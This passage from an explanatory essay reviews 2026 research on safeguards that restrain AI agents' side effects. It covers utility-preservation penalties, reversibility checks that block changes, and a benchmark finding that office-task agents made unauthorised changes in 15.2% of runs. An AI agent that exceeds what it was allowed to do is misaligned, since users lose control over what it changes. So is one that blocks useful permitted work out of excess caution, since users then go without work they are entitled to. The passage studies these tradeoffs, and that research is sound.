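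### Tests on language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. Smaller models score each possible action and a safe default action, and the penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores. The penalty weight rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one, until the rate of harm settles near a chosen target.

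In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with moral choices while five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for qualities such as honesty and fairness. The table gives averages over ten games of 100 steps, counting only violations that the agent could have avoided:

| Method | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
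| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target reduced violations without reducing the reward, but stricter targets did reduce it. The method needs a safe default and a measurement of harm after each step. In this test, the researchers had also told the smaller models which moral concerns to look for. Overman and Bayati note that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against very rare disasters.

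*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility more directly. Before an agent changes a booking or customer record, a program searches a set of rules for a way to undo the change. It scores each undo step from zero to one and blocks the change if any step scores below 0.8.

They tested it with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tests, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from zero to one, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models did worse, including one that fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

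The scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so a lower score might still be worthwhile if the blocked changes were dangerous. But people had to write the undo rules for each business by hand. A rule of this kind would also be awkward for buses, because passengers can't get back the two minutes they lose in a hold.

Another option is to list what the agent may do and treat every other change as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this standard to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer may not also comment on a linked internal ticket. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. In many of those runs, the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked what the user meant. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still included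 an unauthorised change.

In a follow-up test with three models, instructions to ask for confirmation reduced violations by 52% to 71%, but task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change reduced task success by less, but it clearly reduced violations for only one model. The benchmark measures whether the user authorised a change, so some violations may have done no harm.

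### Caution and the knowledge it needs

These results support a general objection to safeguards that penalize all change. Such safeguards also block useful change, and to make them more selective, someone has to supply information about what matters. A person with that information could often have listed the cost in the first place.

A designer can easily include such information without noticing, as the bus calculation shows. The penalty reduced harmful holds on fuller buses because it measured changes in everyone's arrival time, including passengers'. If it had measured only the buses' positions, a hold would have incurred the same penalty with thirty people on board as with none.

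A safeguard may need less information than a complete reward. An operator can record supervisors' decisions without knowing all the reasons for them, and a list of permitted changes can be much shorter than a list of possible harms. Turner and colleagues' random auxiliary rewards needed no information about particular side effects, although they have shown this only in very small worlds.

Accepting lower performance can be reasonable when a mistake would be permanent. If a cautious robot does too little, its designer can adjust the reward and try again, but correcting the reward won't repair factory equipment that a robot has already broken.

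That argument is weaker for bus holding, where the harm comes from many short delays. A penalty low enough to allow a useful 30-second hold on a nearly empty bus may also allow the same hold on a full one. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs to account for how many people are on board, and a designer who realises this can add riding time to the reward.
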